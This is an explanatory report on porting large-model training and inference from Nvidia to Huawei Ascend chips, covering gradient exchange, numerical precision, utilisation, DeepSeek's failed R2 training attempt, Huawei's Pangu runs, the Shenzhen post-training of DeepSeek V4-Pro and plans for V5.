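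At least one outside company has also run V4-Flash on Ascend. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W8A8)*, a guide from Alauda, which sells software for running AI services, describes a setup with 16 older 910B3 cards in two servers. The two groups of eight cards share a cache, so each can reuse prompts that the other has processed. Alauda tested the service with 8, 16 and 32 simultaneous requests, far below DeepSeek's scale. It used a nightly build of vLLM-Ascend, which is an automatically built development version and not a final release.

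## Training models on Ascend

DeepSeek now serves part of its traffic on Ascend, but in September 2026 it still trained its models mainly on Nvidia chips, according to 雷峰网. Huawei and a few partners have trained large models on Ascend. By December, no leading AI company outside that group was known to have trained a new flagship model on Ascend from scratch.

### Why training is harder to move than inference

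Training also runs a model backwards, to find out how each parameter affected the error. For the earlier multiplication `y = x @ w`, suppose g holds the gradients for y, meaning how much the error changes when each entry of y changes. The backward pass then takes two more multiplications:

gradient for w = xᵀ @ g

gradient for x = g @ wᵀ

The ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places. Matrix multiplication can use much the same kernel in the forward and backward passes, but an operator such as sparse attention needs a separate backward kernel, which someone has to write and test. Most of the faulty Ascend operators that Wen, Ma and colleagues found were of this kind.

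Mistakes also last longer in training, because a wrong number changes the parameters that every later step builds on, whereas in inference it spoils one answer. Even ordinary rounding errors can add up. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, the next number after 1 is about 1.008. If a parameter equals 1 and each update should add 0.001, the result rounds back to 1 every time, so after 1,000 updates the parameter is still 1 instead of 2. Training programs therefore usually keep a second copy of the parameters in 32 bits.

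That copy takes up memory, as do the gradients and the two running averages that the common optimizer AdamW keeps for each parameter. With 16-bit parameters and gradients and 32-bit numbers for the rest, each parameter needs 2 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 bytes. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters needs 25.6 TB for these values, compared with 1.6 TB to store its parameters in 8-bit form for inference.

Training on this scale takes hundreds or thousands of chips working in sync, so one broken chip can stop them all. If each chip fails once in ten years on average, a cluster of 6,000 will have a failure about every 15 hours. If the program saves its state every two hours and takes half an hour to restart, each failure wastes an hour and a half on average, so about a tenth of the total time is lost.

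### How four chips combine their gradients

In data parallelism, the copies of a model train on different text and calculate different gradients, so the chips have to average the gradients before updating the parameters. They usually do this with an operation called all-reduce.

Suppose four chips each have gradients for four parameters:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
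| Chip 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Chip 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Chip 4 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

One common method arranges the chips in a ring. For parameter A, chip 1 sends its value, 2, to chip 2, which adds its own 4 and passes on 6. Chip 3 adds 6 and passes on 12, and chip 4 adds 8 to get 20, then divides by four to get the average, 5. The sums for B, C and D start at other chips, so all the links work at once. After three steps, each chip has the final average for one parameter. In three more steps, the chips pass these averages round the ring until every chip has all four.

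Each chip sends a quarter of its gradients in each of the six steps, or 1.5 times its gradients in total. With 1,000 chips, the total rises only to about twice its gradients, but the number of steps rises to 1,998. A 10-microsecond delay per step would then add about 20 milliseconds, so large systems often exchange data within small groups first.

### Replacing NCCL with HCCL

An ordinary PyTorch program can switch from Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, to Huawei's by changing a name, as the earlier migration example showed. But large training programs often also call NCCL directly and use schedules tuned to its speed. 雷峰网 says the two libraries have completely different interfaces, performance and fault handling, and warns that one badly adapted operation can silently ruin a whole training run.

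In the four-chip example, if the program reads chip 4's gradient for A before it is ready and gets a zero, the average becomes (2 + 4 + 6 + 0) / 4 = 3 instead of 5. Every chip receives the same plausible number, and training continues in slightly the wrong direction.

**Network layout.** Links inside a server are usually much faster than links between servers, so the best route for data depends on the cluster. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a paper by Huawei's Pangu team, describes a two-stage method for sending tokens to experts. Chips first share tokens between servers, then distribute them to the right experts inside each server. By the paper's formulas, a token sent to eight experts would cross between servers three times with this method, compared with eight times with the ordinary one.

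By contrast, a different team using Huawei's CloudMatrix384 system, where all the chips share a fast network, spent only 14.5% of its communication time sending tokens to experts. It therefore rejected a pipeline schedule known from DeepSeek's earlier work, whose main advantage is overlapping that communication with computation. The schedule would also have roughly doubled the memory needed for parameters and gradients. A team that copies its Nvidia setup exactly may therefore include optimizations that its Ascend cluster doesn't need.

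Training programs save time by sending one layer's gradients while the chips calculate the next layer's. Suppose the calculation takes 10 milliseconds per layer. If Nvidia's NCCL takes 8 milliseconds for the exchange, the exchange adds almost no time. If Huawei's HCCL takes 14 on the new cluster, the chips wait 4 milliseconds per layer, or about a quarter of a second per step in a model with 60 layers. The chips must also start their exchanges in the same order, because if one waits to exchange layer 9's gradients while another waits to exchange layer 10's, both may wait forever.

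**Faults.** When a chip stops responding, a time limit in the communication library determines how long the others wait. A short limit can end a healthy run because one server was briefly slow, while a long one leaves thousands of chips idle. Restart scripts written for NCCL's error messages and time limits have to be adapted to HCCL's.

### Measuring utilisation

Utilisation is the useful arithmetic a cluster performs, divided by the theoretical maximum of its chips. Researchers usually call it model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU. A common estimate counts six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass:

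utilisation = 6 × active parameters × tokens per second / (chips × peak operations per second)

Suppose 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 300 trillion operations per second, train a mixture-of-experts model that uses 40 billion parameters per token, and together they process 400,000 tokens per second. The useful work is 6 × 40 billion × 400,000 = 96,000 trillion operations per second. The maximum is 300,000 trillion, so utilisation is 32%.

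The rest goes to waiting, moving data and work that doesn't count as useful. To save memory, for instance, many programs discard intermediate results and recalculate them in the backward pass, which keeps the chips busy but doesn't raise utilisation. A figure measured during normal running also leaves out failures. If the example cluster was down for a tenth of the time, its utilisation over the whole run would be about 29%.

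### DeepSeek's failed attempt in 2025

In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train its R2 model on Ascend. According to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025), the newspaper's three sources said officials had encouraged the company to use Huawei's chips after it released R1 that January. DeepSeek ran into "persistent technical issues" and went back to Nvidia for training, keeping Ascend for inference.

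Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run, which delayed the model's release, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) gives a similar account, but the articles all rest on the same report from unnamed sources, so they count as one piece of evidence. The
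phrase "technical issues" is too broad to show whether kernels, communication or the chips themselves were at fault.

The episode makes it unusually easy to distinguish political pressure from ease of porting. Officials wanted DeepSeek to move to Ascend, but the software or hardware wasn't good enough, and DeepSeek could still turn to Nvidia.

### Pangu and other models trained on Ascend

Huawei had published its own successful training runs a few months earlier. The table compares them with the 2026 work on DeepSeek's V4 models described below.

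| Model | Who reported it | Ascend chips | Parameters | Stage | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra, April 2025 | Huawei | 8,192 | 135 billion | Pre-training and post-training | – |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, May 2025 | Huawei | about 6,000 | 718 billion | All stages | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, July 2026 | Shenzhen research team | 128 | 284 billion | Post-training | – |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, June 2026 | Shenzhen government and research team | at least 1,000 | 1.6 trillion | Post-training | 34.2% |

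*Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) trained on 13.2 trillion tokens. Very deep models can have loss spikes, sudden jumps in error that may require restarting training from an earlier state. Huawei changed how the model rescales values in each layer and reported that this eliminated the spikes. Such spikes also occur on Nvidia chips, so they aren't evidence of a fault in Ascend.

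Huawei's engineers simulated about 10,000 designs for the larger mixture-of-experts model to find one that suited the chip, and settled on 61 layers and 256 experts. The simulator predicted 15.5 seconds for a forward and backward pass on the full cluster, and the real pass took 17.2 seconds. The engineers also recommend sizes that are multiples of 256, which divide evenly into the 16 by 16 blocks that the cube unit processes.

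The engineers split each copy of the model eight ways within layers and into 16 pipeline stages, so each copy took 128 chips. About 6,000 chips held some 47 copies, which had to exchange gradients. Spreading the layers more evenly over the pipeline cut its idle time from 19% to 10.5%. Changes like this, together with better communication and memory use, raised utilisation to 30.0%, from 18.9% on an earlier cluster of about 4,000 chips. Output per chip rose by about 60%, to roughly 240 tokens per second. At that speed, the cluster would need about 105 days of uninterrupted training to process the 13.2 trillion tokens Huawei used for Pangu Ultra.

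Some of these improvements carried over to a smaller model, for which *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports a 35% relative increase in utilisation. This would mean, for example, a rise from 20% to 27%.

These are Huawei's own results, but they are detailed enough to be strong evidence that Ascend could train large models in 2025. They are weaker evidence about porting, because Huawei controlled the chip, the software and the model, and could change any of them when something ran badly. DeepSeek would have had to port a training system built for Nvidia to software whose source code was still largely closed.

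China Telecom's TeleChat3 models, the largest of which has more than a trillion parameters, come closer to a test of Ascend training outside Huawei. But Huawei engineers worked on that project too, and it used MindSpore instead of PyTorch. The checks the team needed before the main training run suggest that a lot can go wrong even with Huawei's help.

### Post-training DeepSeek V4-Pro

On 5 June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a research team had post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro on Ascend 910C chips. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, lists the participants as Huawei, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, the Shenzhen campus of the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data. DeepSeek is not among them. According to the government's social media post, the team used at least 1,000 chips.

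The team's technical report, *SLAI T-Rex* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), lists 64 GB of memory per "NPU". A complete 910C has 128 GB, so the team seems to count each of the chip's two dies as an NPU. If the government counted the same way, the cluster had only about 500 complete chips.

The team updated all 1.6 trillion parameters instead of training a small add-on, as many cheaper projects do. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training data held for the model would fill the memory of 400 such NPUs, not counting intermediate results. The team therefore moved the optimizer's data to the servers' ordinary memory and brought it back in pieces. The next piece was transferred while the NPUs updated the current one, much like double buffering inside a kernel.

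With the publicly available training recipe, utilisation was only 11.67%. The team raised it to 34.22%, enough to shorten a 30-day job to about ten days. A profile of the training shows where the time had been going. Communication took 52.2% of the total, divided as follows:

| Purpose | Share of communication time |
|---|---|
| Combining results within layers and exchanging gradients | 48.4% |
| Passing data between pipeline stages | 36.7% |
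| Sending tokens to experts and back | 14.5% |
| Other | 0.4% |

The team reduced the largest item by splitting the attention layers over two NPUs instead of four. It also made use of the time the chips had spent idle before the number of tokens for each expert was known. One expert in each layer processes every token, so the chips could run that expert during this time.

The backward pass of sparse attention took almost 17% of computing time, more than any other computing kernel. It spent most of that time moving data. Neighbouring tokens select almost the same blocks of earlier text, but the kernel fetched those blocks again for each token. An AI agent built by the team rewrote the kernel to handle several tokens together, which made it 1.21 to 1.24 times as fast.

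Many small kernels caused a different kind of waste. One training step launched 206,503 of them, including about 40,000 that only converted numbers between formats. The team replaced six small kernels for one activation function with one fused kernel, which made that function nearly nine times as fast. The team plans to publish its optimized kernels, which could spare later users some of this work.

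The resulting model also improved at its intended task of turning business problems such as scheduling into mathematical models and code. V4-Pro's average score on four tests rose from 70.2% to 77.3%, while its results on general tests stayed broadly stable. A serious numerical fault would probably have lowered both sets of scores.

The report's main evidence on interruptions is a training run of the smaller V4-Flash, which completed all 800 steps on 128 NPUs without skipping a step or producing an invalid number. This is a good sign, but the run processed at most 840 million tokens (800 steps × 128 sequences × 8,192 tokens), and Pangu Ultra's pre-training used almost 16,000 times as many.

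### Pre-training and post-training

In pre-training, a model starts with random parameters and learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Post-training adapts the pre-trained model, for example to follow instructions or solve a particular type of problem. The Shenzhen team continued next-token training on specialist texts, then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 worked examples. The first step is called continued pre-training, but it started with DeepSeek's finished parameters rather than random ones.

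Pre-training and post-training both use forward and backward passes, an optimizer and gradient exchanges. The work on V4-Pro therefore tested many of the kernels that pre-training would need, on a very large model. It did not test whether thousands of chips could run for months, or whether small errors would build up over trillions of tokens. Post-training also makes small changes to a model that already works, so the team can start again without losing much work and can compare each version with the original, whereas a team in the middle of pre-training has no finished version to compare with.

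A system that can pre-train a model may still have trouble with post-training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek first fine-tuned specialist models and improved them with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and learns from their scores. DeepSeek then trained the final model on answers that model had written, using the specialists as teachers. The chips have to alternate between generating text and updating parameters, and the new parameters must reach the serving program each time. If the training and serving kernels round differently, the two programs can also compute different probabilities for the same answer, which can make learning unstable.

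The Shenzhen team left reinforcement learning for future work. Its result goes well beyond inference on Ascend, but covers only part of DeepSeek's own post-training of V4.

### DeepSeek's plans for V5

Liang Wenfeng told investors that training on more Chinese chips was a major priority, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. He expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. 雷峰网, citing the same report, adds that he called this one of DeepSeek's biggest current bets and said it had to succeed.

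On 3 November the Chinese financial press reported that DeepSeek planned to pre-train its next model, V5, on Ascend. *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) attributes the report to STAR Market Daily, which relied on several industry sources. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes the Ascend 950 as the main hardware planned for the training.

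The timing fits Huawei's plan to supply the 950DT, its version for training and decode, in large numbers from around the turn of the year. But DeepSeek's large order for the 950DT was reportedly meant mainly for inference, so DeepSeek has either changed its plans for some of those chips or expects to get others for training.

DeepSeek is better prepared to train on Ascend than it was with R2. It wrote most of V4's training operators in TileLang and now has Ascend versions of that language and of its own libraries. It still has to replace the remaining Nvidia-specific calls in its training code and test everything together at full scale.

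财联社's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026) argues that if DeepSeek completes V5's pre-training on Ascend, V5 would be the first model to show that a top Chinese model can be pre-trained on Chinese chips. Huawei would presumably say its Pangu models had already shown this. But V5 would be a more useful test for other developers, because DeepSeek can compare the results with those from its established training system on Nvidia chips.

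DeepSeek's plan is weak evidence that porting has become easy. The company's access to new Nvidia chips was already uncertain before the US tightened its rules on overseas data centres later in November, so it had reason to switch even if porting was difficult. Liang also reportedly believes that Chinese chips will eventually compete with the world's best and that DeepSeek should adapt to them early. Even with Ascend as the core hardware, DeepSeek could still use Nvidia chips for smaller experiments or later stages of V5's training.
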